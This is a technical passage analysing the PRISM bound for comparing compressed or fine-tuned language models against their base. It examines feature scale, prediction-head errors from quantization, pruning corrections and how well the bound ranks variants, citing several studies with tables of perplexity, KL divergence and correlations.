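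Like Ω, ρ can hide differences between tokens. It would rise by the same amount if a tenth of the tokens had features slightly more than twice as long and the rest were unchanged.

At 2 bits, the direction of the change is fairly consistent. The Q2_K variant had a larger ρ than its base in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and all six exceptions were instruction-tuned models. Apart from the Qwen case, the changes were about 5% at most. At higher bit-widths, the direction varies. On ARC, the features of the Q3_K_M variant of Qwen3-8B-Base were 3.8% shorter than the base's, while those of its Q2_K variant were 1.8% longer.

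ρ can separate variants that Ω and the feature term barely distinguish. On ARC, the 4-bit NF4 and FP4 variants of Llama-3.1-8B have almost the same Ω (0.916 and 0.912) and feature terms (151 and 150). But NF4 lengthened the features by 3.8% and FP4 shortened them by 1.3%, so the two formats must have shifted energy between channels differently. The risk gap is 0.047 for NF4 and 0.093 for FP4, though nothing in the data links that difference to scale.

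### Measured changes after fine-tuning

The direction of the change after LoRA training depends on both the task and the model. The table gives the change in ρ, calculated from Lin and Sun's values, after 300 steps without added regularization.

| Reference set | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ | Qwen3-8B-Base, TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B-Base, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | +0.1% | −2.7% | −1.7% | −2.3% |
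| MMLU | +0.4% | −2.8% | −1.4% | −1.4% |
| SQuAD | +1.4% | +0.6% | −1.9% | −3.7% |
| TriviaQA | +4.2% | +0.4% | −6.5% | −2.0% |
| GSM8K | +0.9% | +0.2% | +0.9% | −2.7% |

Scale is usually the smaller part here too. For Llama trained on TruthfulQA and measured on TriviaQA, the shape part is about 280 times the scale part. The largest believable share for scale is about a third of the squared difference, in Qwen trained on BBQ and measured on SQuAD.

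The larger shares that appear in the GSM8K results are doubtful. In 10 of the 12 fine-tuning runs that Lin and Sun tabulate, including runs with regularization, Ω on GSM8K is 1.0000 and the feature term equals K_feat times the change in ρ, as if the features had changed length without turning. For Qwen trained on BBQ, the features would have changed length by 2.7% without turning, which the final normalization rules out if the gains stayed fixed. Even the 16-bit copy of the same base had a measurable change in shape on GSM8K, and the change after 300 steps of training should be at least as large. Most likely a numerical error pushed Ω to 1 or slightly above, and the code capped it. The true feature terms would then be larger than the printed ones, and these runs are not evidence of drift in scale alone.

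### When a change in ρ is worth reading

If all the features became 16% longer without changing direction, every score would be multiplied by 1.16. The tokens would keep the same order, but the model would become more confident. In the "Paris" example, the probability of "Paris" would rise from 0.844 to 0.887. If "Lyon" were the correct answer, the loss would rise from 2.17 to 2.45. A large change in ρ is therefore a reason to check whether the variant's confidence still matches its accuracy.

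A small change in ρ is rarely worth following up on its own, even if it is real. In the 16-bit copies, ρ changed by at most 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.18 for Qwen3-8B-Base, so a change of 1 is well above numerical noise, but it is a poor indicator of harm. After BBQ training, Qwen's ρ fell by about 2% on both ARC and TriviaQA, but the risk gap was 0.288 on ARC and 0.0035 on TriviaQA.

Scale is worth examining separately when it accounts for a noticeable share of the squared difference, or when two variants with similar Ω have moved in opposite directions. The evaluator should first check that the base and variant have identical final gains, a comparison of only 4,096 numbers per model. If they do, the saved features are enough to identify the channels involved. The evaluator can calculate each channel's share of the energy, e_c, by dividing its feature coordinate by its gain, squaring the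 result and dividing by d, and then compare the average shares in the two models.

Lin and Sun take a scale mismatch as a sign of activation outliers, which are channels with values far larger than the rest. That may be right for Qwen's Q2_K variant, but they did not test it. As the example with input (10, 1) showed, an outlier can lower ρ as well as raise it. An outlier that is the same size in both models doesn't change ρ.

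### Scale changes inside the backbone

Activation sizes can change earlier in the network even when ρ doesn't. Each step inside a block of these models starts with its own RMSNorm, so if the running sum of the residual connections doubles, the next step still computes the same correction but adds it to a vector twice as large. Suppose the sum is (3, 1) and the correction is (0, 2), giving (3, 3). With the sum doubled to (6, 2), the result is (6, 4), which points about 11 degrees away from (3, 3). If the gains are equal, the final normalization gives both vectors the same length, so the head receives a change only in direction, although the original change was only in scale.

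Activation outliers matter mainly inside the network. When software rounds activations with one shared step, the largest value sets the step size, as it does for weights. If the largest value is 100, the 8-bit step is 0.79, and an ordinary activation of 0.3 rounds to 0. To avoid this, LLM.int8(), the method behind the BitsAndBytes INT8 format, keeps outlier channels in higher precision.

Outliers also affect pruning. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the root of the summed squares of its input channel's activations on sample text, so one very active channel raises the scores of all the weights that read from it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, replaced that activation factor with the fourth root of the channel's variance. For a channel that averages zero but has 100 times the standard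 deviation of the others, the factor falls from 100 times theirs to 10 times. They also lowered the scores of channels whose weights vary widely. With half the weights removed, the two changes together reduced the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 6.42 to 6.32 and that of the 13B model from 5.46 to 5.43. These gains are small, and they don't measure the size of the outliers.

#### Energy lost by pruning

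Yu and colleagues found a larger effect from restoring the scale of the weights after pruning. Setting weights to zero reduces the energy of a weight matrix, which tends to weaken the layer's output. Their correction measures this energy in the weights, not in the activations. For each column of the matrix, which holds the weights that read one input channel, let E₀ be the sum of squared deviations from the column's original mean, and E₁ the same sum after pruning, around the same mean. The method multiplies the deviations of the surviving weights by

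√(E₀ / E₁)

and then repeats the procedure for the rows. It limits the column factors to a fixed range and keeps the removed weights at zero. For a column of 3, −3, 1 and −1, the mean is 0 and the energy is 20. Removing the two smallest weights leaves 18, so the factor is 1.054 and the survivors become 3.16 and −3.16.

The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text. "Half" means Wanda removed half the weights, and "2 of 4" means it removed two from every group of four.

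| Model | Weights removed | Unpruned | Wanda | Wanda with energy correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Half | 6.14 | 9.86 | 8.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 of 4 | 6.85 | 61.50 | 9.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | Half | 2.86 | 5.80 | 6.83 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 of 4 | 2.86 | 9.39 | 54.02 |

With half the weights removed, the correction lowered perplexity in seven of nine models pruned with Wanda, made no difference in one and raised it in Llama 3 70B. The improvements suggest that lost scale caused part of the damage, but the evidence is indirect because Yu and colleagues reported perplexity and accuracy, not how much the activations had shrunk. The Llama 3 70B results show that matching the energy of the weights does not guarantee a better output.

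#### Measuring a change after normalization

The effect of removing part of a network depends on what the next normalization does with the remainder. Li and Xu (2027), in *FN-Prune*, use this to choose which experts to delete from mixture-of-experts models. Let x be the running sum after a block's experts have added their outputs, c one expert's contribution, and N the next RMSNorm. The expert's score is the average of

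‖N(x) − N(x − c)‖²

over all the tokens of a sample text, with a value of zero wherever the router did not choose that expert. The method deletes the experts with the lowest scores. For the last block, N is the final normalization, so the score is the mean squared feature difference that removing the expert's contribution would cause.

If s and s′ are the root-mean-square sizes of x and x − c, the difference has two parts:

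N(x) − N(x − c) = g ⊙ [c/s′ − x(1/s′ − 1/s)]

where ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. The first part is the removed content, and the second comes from rescaling what remains. Suppose x is (2, 2) and both gains are 1. Removing (1, 1) leaves (1, 1), which has the same direction, so the two parts cancel and the score is 0. Removing (1, −1), which is just as long, leaves (1, 3) and gives a score of 0.42. The size of a contribution is therefore not enough to predict the effect of removing it.

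Li and Xu compared this score with a simpler rule that deletes the least-used experts, removing the same number from each layer. With half the experts removed, the perplexity of the small open model OLMoE was 32.48 under their score and 49.14 under the simpler rule, compared with 15.41 for the full model. Their score also gave lower perplexity on Qwen3-30B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5. With a quarter of the experts removed, it helped only on ERNIE, where perplexity fell from 8.50 to 8.27.

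They also tried three other scores on OLMoE and ERNIE, including the plain squared length of an expert's contribution. The normalized difference had the best average, but on ERNIE the squared length did better when averaged only over tokens that used the expert. None of these scores fully describes the pruned model, because the scores hold the router's choices fixed, while the pruned model sends tokens to other experts after the deletion.

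## Changes in the prediction head

The scores come straight from the prediction head, so no later layer can correct an error there. People who compress models often give the head extra bits for this reason. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a model card for a compressed model, gives this reason for keeping the head at 8 bits when most of the other dense weights have 4. *FlashHead* (2026), a paper on faster prediction heads, says that quantizing the head often lowers accuracy.

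Lin and Sun found that the head term makes up most of the PRISM bound in lightly quantized GGUF variants of Qwen3-8B-Base. This seems to support the caution above, but a large head term can consist almost entirely of tiny errors on tokens that the model would never have produced. The evaluator has to measure a changed head's effect on the loss to find out whether it does harm.

### Head errors that the features never meet

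As noted earlier, differences between the two heads don't add to the head term in directions where the features have no component.

Suppose the reference set contains two feature vectors, (2, 0) and (4, 0). If the variant's column for "Paris" is wrong by (0, 5), the score of "Paris" doesn't change for either vector, because both have 0 as their second coordinate, and the head term is zero. If the column is instead wrong by (0.1, 0), an error 50 times smaller, the score changes by 0.2 and 0.4. The covariance matrix of these features is diagonal, with entries 10 and 0. The mean squared score change is therefore 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and the head term is √2 × √0.1, or about 0.45.

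This holds only for the text in the reference set. Llama-3.1-8B's 511 feature vectors on MMLU span at most 511 of 4,096 dimensions. In the remaining 3,585 or more, the two heads could differ by any amount without affecting the head term. Rounding spreads its errors over all directions, so this limit probably matters little for a quantized head. It could matter for a fine-tuned head, because training on medical text, for example, might mostly change how the head maps features that MMLU questions rarely produce. The reference set for such a variant should include text similar to the fine-tuning data.

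### The head term in quantized variants

On SQuAD, the Q6_K variant of Qwen3-8B-Base has a feature term of 26.8 and a head term of 77.4, so the head accounts for about three quarters of the bound. The BitsAndBytes INT8 variant keeps the base model's head, so its head term is 0, and its feature term is 42.1. Its bound is less than half that of Q6_K, but both risk gaps are small, at 0.021 for Q6_K and 0.012 for INT8.

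Lin and Sun use the Q6_K variant as their example of divergence in the head. Its head has certainly changed, but comparison with the other GGUF variants on the same text shows that its head term is a poor indicator of the harm.

| Format | Feature term | Head term | Head term ÷ variant's feature scale | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 12.5 | 24.5 | 0.082 | 0.005 |
| Q6_K | 26.8 | 77.4 | 0.259 | 0.021 |
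| Q5_K_M | 40.4 | 77.3 | 0.259 | 0.028 |
| Q4_K_M | 66.7 | 77.8 | 0.259 | 0.117 |
| Q3_K_M | 142.6 | 77.2 | 0.259 | 0.280 |
| Q2_K | 236.3 | 79.7 | 0.259 | 0.857 |

From Q6_K to Q2_K, the risk gap grows fortyfold, while the head term grows by 3%. The fourth column, calculated from Lin and Sun's numbers rather than taken from their paper, divides the head term by the feature scale. This makes the variants comparable, because the same head error produces larger score errors when the features are longer. The ratio is the same for all five formats, which indicates that they all contain the same 6-bit head, llama.cpp's default for these formats. The head term is slightly larger at Q2_K because the features are longer.

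The ratio also barely depends on the text. For the Q6_K variant, it lies between 0.258 and 0.260 on all five benchmarks. We would expect this if rounding errors had no preferred direction, but it could also happen if the features on every benchmark shared one dominant direction. In either case, the head term of a rounded head depends on little besides the number of bits in the head and the length of the features.

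Adding the head term can even put two variants in the wrong order. The Q6_K variant's bound is 1.6 to 2.5 times the INT8 variant's on all five benchmarks, but its risk gap is smaller on ARC (0.0045 compared with 0.0626), MMLU and GSM8K.

### Small errors across a large vocabulary

The head term is large partly because it adds up squared score errors over the whole vocabulary. Dividing 77.4 by √2 gives 54.7, the root-mean-square length of the list of score errors. Qwen's list has 151,936 entries, so dividing again by the square root of that number gives a typical error of 0.14 per score. (This calculation and the two that follow also start from Lin and Sun's figures but are not theirs.)

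An error of 0.14 in a score changes the odds between two tokens by about 15%, which can reverse a close decision but rarely matters otherwise. For small, independent errors of this size, the expected increase in the loss is at most half their variance, or about 0.01. That could be as much as half of the Q6_K variant's risk gap, but only about 1% of the Q2_K variant's. The estimate assumes that the likely tokens have errors of typical size, which the head term cannot show.

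The head term can also be large when the loss doesn't change. If every score rose by 0.14, the head term would again be 77.4, but the softmax would cancel the shift.

The compression method in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) creates such a shift on purpose. It subtracts a multiple t of the average token vector from every column before rounding the head, which changes the rounding but not the full-precision probabilities. The method tries 14 values of t and keeps the one that gives the lowest KL divergence from the original model on a validation text.

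When the head of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was rounded to 4 bits in the simplest way, the KL divergence was 1.23 without a shift, 0.81 with t = 1, which centres the token vectors exactly, and 0.35 with t = 4. Comparing a shifted head directly with the base's would make the deliberate shift look like damage. Subtracting the average column from the difference between the heads, as suggested earlier, prevents this.

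Even after that correction, a larger score error can go with better predictions. Kadav and colleagues studied Phi-4-mini under a rounding method that gives more weight to the most active channels. They removed any shift common to all scores and sorted the score errors by the probability that the original model gave each token.

| Token's probability in the original model | Share of total probability | Squared score error, t = 0 | Squared score error, t = 4 |
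|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 84.8% | 35 | 13 |
| From one in a million to 1% | 15.0% | 10,813 | 5,279 |
| Below one in a million | 0.2% | 132,570 | 288,853 |

At t = 0, about 92% of the squared error was on tokens with a combined probability of 0.2%. At t = 4, the total error doubled, but KL fell from 0.94 to 0.26 because the errors on likely tokens shrank. The head term weights all these tokens equally, so it would have risen even though KL fell.

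A better measure weights each error by the token's probability. If e_v is the error in the score of token v and p_v is its probability in the original model, then for small errors

KL ≈ ½ Σ_v p_v (e_v − ē)², where ē = Σ_v p_v e_v

In Kadav and colleagues' tests on Phi-4-mini, this approximation was within about 12% of the true KL divergence. Subtracting ē removes any shift shared by all tokens, and unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing. An evaluator who has both heads doesn't need the approximation and can simply apply them to the variant's features and calculate the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities.

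### Running the base's head on the variant's features

KL divergence shows how much the head changes the predictions, but not whether they become worse. For that, the evaluator can use the hybrid model from the derivation of the bound, in which the base's head reads the variant's features. Its mean loss, R_hyb, divides the loss difference exactly:

R₁ − R₀ = (R_hyb − R₀) + (R₁ − R_hyb)

The first bracket is the change due to the features and the second is the change due to the head. Both are signed, so the second is negative if the head improves the predictions. Lin and Sun use the hybrid in their proof, but their tables list the terms of the bound, not the hybrid's loss.

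The opposite exchange, which applies the variant's head to the base's features, also divides the change in loss exactly between features and head. The two divisions nearly agree in the earlier "Paris" example, where the features shrink and the column for "Paris" also changes. With the hybrid, the features add 0.067 to the loss and the head adds 0.184, compared with 0.075 and 0.175 with the opposite exchange.

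They can also disagree completely. For example, we can add a third coordinate that is 0 in the base's features and in every column of its head. In the variant, the features' third coordinate becomes 1, and the column for "Paris" becomes (3, 1, −2). The scores of "Lyon" and "the" are still 3 and 2.

| Features | Head | Score of "Paris" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 5 | 0.170 |
| Variant | Base | 5 | 0.170 |
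| Base | Variant | 5 | 0.170 |
| Variant | Variant | 3 | 0.862 |

The hybrid in the second row has the same loss as the base, so in this division the head accounts for the whole increase of 0.69. In the opposite exchange, shown in the third row, the features account for all of it. Both calculations are correct, because the loss rises only when the two faults occur together.

Someone planning a repair can use R₁ − R_hyb as the improvement from restoring the base's head, and the corresponding difference for the opposite exchange as the improvement from restoring the backbone. In this example, either repair would be enough. If the two divisions differ noticeably on real text, it is best to report both, because there is no single correct share for the head.

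With GGUF files, an evaluator can also build the hybrid as a working model. Debian's manual page lists an option that leaves the output weights unquantized. If the model stores its head separately, two files made with the same settings except for this option should differ only in the head. Both can generate text, so the comparison can include tasks that teacher forcing doesn't cover.

### Experiments with quantized heads

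Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, tested the head in this way on generated answers. They gave models prompts in which a detail about a person, such as a mood or a favourite colour, is updated repeatedly, and then asked for the latest value. BitsAndBytes' NF4 format made three models worse at this task when there were many updates.

To measure how much of the damage came from the head, they first set the software not to quantize it. This changed none of the 5,050 answers, because the software had never quantized the head. They then converted the head to 4 bits themselves. The table shows accuracy at the number of updates they chose for each model.

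| Model | Updates | Full precision | 4-bit backbone | 4-bit backbone and head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64 | 81.0% | 68.3% | 68.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16 | 44.0% | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 8 | 61.8% | 54.0% | 54.0% |

Quantizing the head changed about 4% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy in any of the models. It accounted for at most 2.5% of the total accuracy loss.

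This is good evidence that the backbone caused the failures on this task, but weaker evidence that 4-bit heads are safe. The answers are single common words, and almost every wrong answer was an earlier value of the same attribute, such as a previous mood, so the model probably went wrong before the head. The experiment also tested the quantized head only on backbones that were already quantized.

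#### A 4-bit head that did more damage

Kocabay, Akkuş and Yüksel (2026), in *ARCHead*, found much more damage from 4-bit heads. They left the backbone of Qwen3-8B-Base in 16 bits, compressed only the head, and measured the result on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. In the table, "simple 4-bit" means rounding in small groups with no correction, and ARCHead is their method. The typical score errors are calculated from their squared errors, assuming these are sums over the vocabulary, as in their formula.

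| Head | Size relative to 16-bit | Typical score error | Top-ranked token unchanged | KL | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 50% | 0.07 | 97.6% | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Simple 4-bit | 27% | 0.84 | 77.0% | 0.167 | 0.140 |
| ARCHead | 26% | 0.22 | 93.1% | 0.011 | 0.007 |

The simple 4-bit head changed the top-ranked token at nearly a quarter of positions and raised perplexity by 15%. ARCHead, which is slightly smaller, raised it by 0.7%. The 8-bit head had lower score error and KL divergence than ARCHead but increased the loss more, so loss differences of about 0.01 are probably too small to rank heads by.

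These results also give a rough check on the Q6_K variant. Its typical score error of 0.14 is between those of the 8-bit head, which added 0.017 to the loss, and ARCHead, which added 0.007. The texts are different, but this fits the earlier estimate that the 6-bit head adds about 0.01 at most.

ARCHead's correction uses the same idea as the covariance weighting in PRISM. ARCHead first builds a compressed head and calculates the error left in each column. It then gives more weight to errors in directions where the features are large, finds the six most important patterns in the weighted error, and stores them as a correction in two thin matrices. Without the correction, the compressed head raised perplexity by 13.4%.

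Just six patterns were enough for a head with 4,096 rows. This is probably because Qwen's features have much of their length in a few directions, so errors in those directions cause most of the harm. A large component shared by all the features, which was one possible explanation for Qwen's high Ω, would have this effect.

A GPTQ-style 4-bit head of about the same size, which also used sample activations to choose its rounding, raised perplexity by only about 1%, so the damage was avoidable at 4 bits.

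Kocabay and colleagues also put ARCHead on backbones that were already quantized, so their results show the head's effect when combined with different backbones. The table gives the increase in loss over the original model.

| Backbone | Original head | ARCHead | Added by the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.006 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.007 |

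The head adds almost the same amount in each case, so the order of the exchange hardly matters here. The simple 4-bit head has much larger errors, so it might interact more with a damaged backbone, but there are no reported results for that combination.

#### Why the two results differ

Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati counted correct answers, while Kocabay and colleagues found damage in the loss and the top-ranked tokens. Kocabay and colleagues' simple 4-bit head also looked harmless when they measured accuracy, so accuracy tests alone would have missed the 15% rise in perplexity. The head scored 50.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, compared with 50.4% for the original head. On WinoGrande it scored 64.8%, compared with 63.2%.

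The two studies also rounded the weights differently. NF4's 16 levels are closer together near zero, where most weights are, while ordinary 4-bit integers are evenly spaced. NF4 may therefore have caused smaller errors in the head, though neither study compared the two formats on the same head.

The base model matters at least as much. The simple 4-bit head raised perplexity by only 1.3% on Google's Gemma-4-E4B. In Kadav and colleagues' tests, simple 4-bit rounding of the head gave a KL divergence of 0.02 for Qwen3.5 and 0.05 for Gemma 3, but 1.23 for Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini's perplexity rose from 11.65 to 40.57 with simple rounding, but only to 13.67 with GPTQ and 12.23 with GPTQ plus the shift. A 4-bit head therefore needs separate testing for each base model and rounding method.

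### Models that share one matrix between input and output

Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use one table as both embedding and head. During training, both uses update each row of the table, as *onóna* (2026), a paper on extending such models, explains.

Rounding a tied embedding table raises both terms of the PRISM bound because it changes the backbone's input as well as the output scores. A large feature term in such a variant therefore doesn't prove that anything is wrong inside the blocks.

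The hybrid test still works if the evaluator swaps the table only at the output. The variant's features come from a run with its own rounded input table, so R₁ − R_hyb measures only the effect of the output scoring, while R_hyb − R₀ includes the effect of the rounded inputs. To separate the effect of those inputs from that of the blocks, the evaluator has to run the variant again with the base's input table.

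A working hybrid has to store separate input and output tables. Kadav and colleagues kept the original input table of Phi-4-mini, a tied model, and added a separate 4-bit head, which increased the weights from 7.17 to 7.47 GiB. The damage they measured therefore came from the output scoring alone. In GGUF files, the option to leave the output weights unquantized refers to a tensor that a tied model may not have. llama.cpp's quantization code checks for this, and an evaluator should too before assuming that two files differ only in the head.

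Tying alone doesn't make a head fragile. Gemma-3-1B is also tied, and when Safronov quantized its head and ten of its 26 feed-forward layers to 8 bits, perplexity rose by only 0.85% and the top-ranked token stayed the same 98.9% of the time. In Kocabay and colleagues' study, the simple 4-bit head did the most damage to Qwen3-8B-Base, which has separate tables.

### A small output layer in a robot-control model

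The most severe damage from an output layer occurred in a robot-control model. In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, has a 7-billion-parameter language backbone and a small network that outputs the movements. The last layer of that network has only 28,672 weights.

When Xu and colleagues rounded this layer's weights to 4 bits and its inputs to 8 bits, the success rate on a set of simulated tasks fell from 100% to 18%. Doing the same to the other layers of the movement network, which have about 151 million weights, left success at 99% or higher. Quantizing all 442 eligible layers of the model gave a success rate of 21.5%, and leaving out just the last layer raised it to 97.5%.

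The rounded inputs probably caused most of this failure. With 4-bit weights throughout the model and unrounded inputs, success was 96.0%. But rounding the weights alone can also cause failure. On a set of longer tasks, rounding only the last layer's weights to 3 bits reduced success from 92.5% to 12.5%.

Rounding the head's inputs would also be a problem for PRISM. The rounding happens between the final normalization and the multiplication by the head, so features saved at the usual point would not include it. The calculated scores would then differ from those the variant produces, and the bound might not hold. If a model's head rounds its inputs, the evaluator should save the features after the rounding.

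A last layer like this outputs movements instead of token scores, so it is not a prediction head in the language-model sense. It has no softmax to cancel a shift common to all outputs, and no large set of unlikely tokens on which errors would have little effect. Each movement also changes what the camera sees next, so an error can affect every later step. Text generation has a similar feedback loop, but a small score error usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, and the text then continues as it would have without the error.

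Even among robot models, the last layer is not always sensitive. In another model, π0.5, the corresponding layer has 32,800 weights, and rounding both its weights and its inputs to 4 bits reduced success only from 99% to 97%. Testing parts separately can also be misleading. Rounding π0.5's attention layers in the movement network lowered success by 1 point and rounding a group of normalization layers lowered it by 5.5, but Xu and colleagues found that rounding both groups together lowered it by 97.5.

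## How far the bound and its rankings can be trusted

The PRISM bound on the loss difference for a 16-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU is 6.1. A difference that large would change perplexity by a factor of about 440, but the measured difference is 0.0017. For the Q2_K variant, the bound is about 730 times the measured difference, which is one of the lower ratios. The lowest ratio is 188 among all the quantized variants in Lin and Sun's tables whose features changed at all.

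Lin and Sun use the bound to rank variants, not to estimate the loss. Ranking requires only that a variant with a larger bound usually has a larger gap.

### Why the bound is so loose

Lin and Sun give two reasons why the bound is loose. First, it applies the steepest possible slope to every token, as described earlier. Second, it adds up the sizes of the changes at different tokens, whereas increases and decreases partly cancel in the mean loss.

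Cancellation matters most when the drift is small. If the features at one token move by a small vector Δ, then

change in loss ≈ ∇ℓ · Δ + ½ κ ‖Δ‖²

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the movement. The first part can be positive or negative. If it averages to zero over many tokens, only the second part remains in the mean, and it grows with the square of the distance. Halving the drift then halves the feature term but cuts the gap to a quarter.

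The Llama-3.1-8B results roughly fit this. From Q4_K_M to Q2_K, the feature term grew by a factor of 3.1 to 3.4 on four of the five benchmarks. Squaring those factors predicts that the gap would grow by a factor of 10 to 12, and it grew by a factor of 8 to 14. On ARC, the fifth benchmark, the predicted factor was 15 and the actual factor was 56.

The bound is also loose for a reason Lin and Sun don't discuss. It allows for features that move straight along the gradient, the worst direction. Random movements, as described earlier, have only a small component along any given line in so many dimensions. For the Q2_K variant on MMLU, accounting for this alone would divide the feature term by about 80, from 248 to about 3.

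Real movements aren't random, so their direction has to be measured as well as their length. A movement changes the log-odds between the two leading tokens by its dot product with the difference between their vectors in the head. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examines movements confined to the directions that affect the scores least overall. In all ten models tested, the excess loss from these movements was near or below zero in documents where less than 5% of the difference between the two leading tokens' vectors lay in those directions. The excess loss was concentrated in documents where that share was large.

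A loose bound can still rank variants well, but good average results don't show that it will do so reliably. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested measures for predicting how well a network performs on new data, many of them derived from loose bounds. Some did well on average, but every measure failed completely in at least one experimental setting.

### How well the bound ranks variants

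The Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same n variants. If d is the difference between a variant's two ranks, and there are no ties,

r_s = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 when the rankings agree, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Lin and Sun's MMLU table lists 11 variants of Llama-3.1-8B. Five have the same rank by bound and by gap, and the others differ by one to three places. The squared differences add up to 28, so r_s is 0.87. (Their own figure, which includes one more variant, is 0.90.)

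For quantized variants of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlations average 0.875 over five benchmarks and range from 0.53 to 1.00. Lin and Sun also tested five other models, for which the correlations in their tables average 0.76.

For LoRA checkpoints of Llama, the mean correlation is 0.831. The correlation is 0.958 after training on TruthfulQA, which implies about 0.70 after training on BBQ. These correlations come from checkpoints saved every 25 steps of the same training run. Features and losses both tend to move further from the base as training continues, so the number of training steps might rank the checkpoints about as well as the bound does. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) counts a whole run as one observation because checkpoints from the same run are so strongly correlated.

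Lin and Sun also checked whether teacher forcing distorts the ranking. Each of 12 quantized Llama variants generated answers of up to 128 tokens to 100 GSM8K problems, and the variant and its base then scored that text. The bound ranked the gaps at 0.947 on these answers, compared with 0.958 for teacher forcing on the same problems. This suggests that the ranking holds up when early mistakes affect later text. But each variant chose its own most likely tokens, so its loss is small, and the gap here mainly measures how unlikely those tokens are under the base, not whether the answers were right.

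#### A simpler ranking

The tested variants run from 16 bits down to 2, and almost any sensible measure would show more damage at 2 bits than at 8, so a fair baseline for the bound is the number of bits itself. Ranking the tabulated variants of the two main models by their nominal bits, with equal ranks for ties, gives a mean correlation with the gap of 0.85, the same as the bound's mean on those variants. Both means are calculated here from Lin and Sun's tables. The bound does slightly better on Llama, and the bit count does slightly better on Qwen.

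A measurement is more useful for comparing formats with equal bit counts. Among Llama's four 4-bit variants (Q4_K_M, GPTQ, NF4 and FP4), the bound's mean correlation with the gap is 0.48. That figure is very uncertain because each ranking has only four variants. It suggests that the bound helps choose between formats of the same size, but much less reliably than the headline figure implies.

### Variants that are all close to the base

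The closest independent evidence concerns KL divergence and perplexity. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 quantized variants of Qwen3.6-35B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a Mistral coding model, on tests of coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following.

| Variants compared | Qwen3.6-35B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
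| Low KL divergence | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| At least 99% of the base's score | −0.07 | −0.23 |

The figures are Spearman correlations between KL divergence and the average test score, so a useful measure should give a strongly negative correlation. Among variants close to the base, none of the correlations is statistically significant. The second row is partly circular, because Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff so that the correlation below it would not be significant. The third row avoids that problem, although selecting variants with similar scores also tends to weaken a correlation. The groups have only 16 to 22 variants, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

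Fourteen versions of the measurement, including ones that used longer texts or agreement on the top-ranked token, gave the same result. To find out why, Nikolić and colleagues separated the number of changed verdicts from their direction. Among the near-base variants, KL correlated with how many verdicts changed (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral), but only weakly with whether the changes were gains or losses.

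PRISM's feature term also measures distance but not direction, so it probably has the same weakness, though nobody has tested it against accuracy in this way. A different kind of geometric measurement has a similar threshold. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) measures the text that quantized models generate, using the internal vectors other models produce when they process it. These measurements detected severe damage but did not cleanly separate a 4-bit AWQ variant of Llama from the original.

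### Comparison with CKA and SVCCA

Lin and Sun tested the older similarity measures on the same features, variants and gaps as PRISM. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation over Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base on five benchmarks.

| Measure | Mean correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 − CKA | 0.899 |
| 1 − SVCCA | 0.899 |
| 1 − Ω (shape alone) | 0.890 |
| Feature term (shape and scale) | 0.888 |
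| Full bound, identity map | 0.875 |
| Full bound, Procrustes map | 0.906 |

None of the differences between PRISM and the older measures is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With ten combinations of model and benchmark, the test could easily miss a difference of a few hundredths. Lin and Sun say the results are similar because variants of one model differ mainly in how far their features have moved, so any measure that rises with that distance ranks them in nearly the same order.

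They answer that PRISM's advantages are the division into scale, shape and head, a shape term that can also guide training, and stability on small reference sets. They do not think its ranking sets it apart.

The reply is reasonable, but it means the ranking results provide almost no support for the division. The feature term depends on the total distance between the features, however that distance divides into scale and shape. Adding the head term slightly worsens the ranking under the identity map. Showing that PRISM locates a fault correctly requires other evidence, for example from exchanging parts between the models.

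### Very small reference sets

The same pass through the models produces both the features and the gap, so there is no need to predict the gap on a full reference set. Lin and Sun therefore asked which measurement best recovers the full ranking from a few examples. They ranked 12 Llama variants using between 8 and 512 examples per benchmark and compared each ranking with the ranking by gap on all 512.

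| Examples | Gap itself | 1 − CKA | 1 − SVCCA | Feature term, identity map | Bound, Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.795 | 0.903 | 0.083 | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| 32 | 0.825 | 0.932 | 0.821 | 0.927 | 0.931 |
| 128 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.894 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| 512 | 1 (the target) | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.932 |

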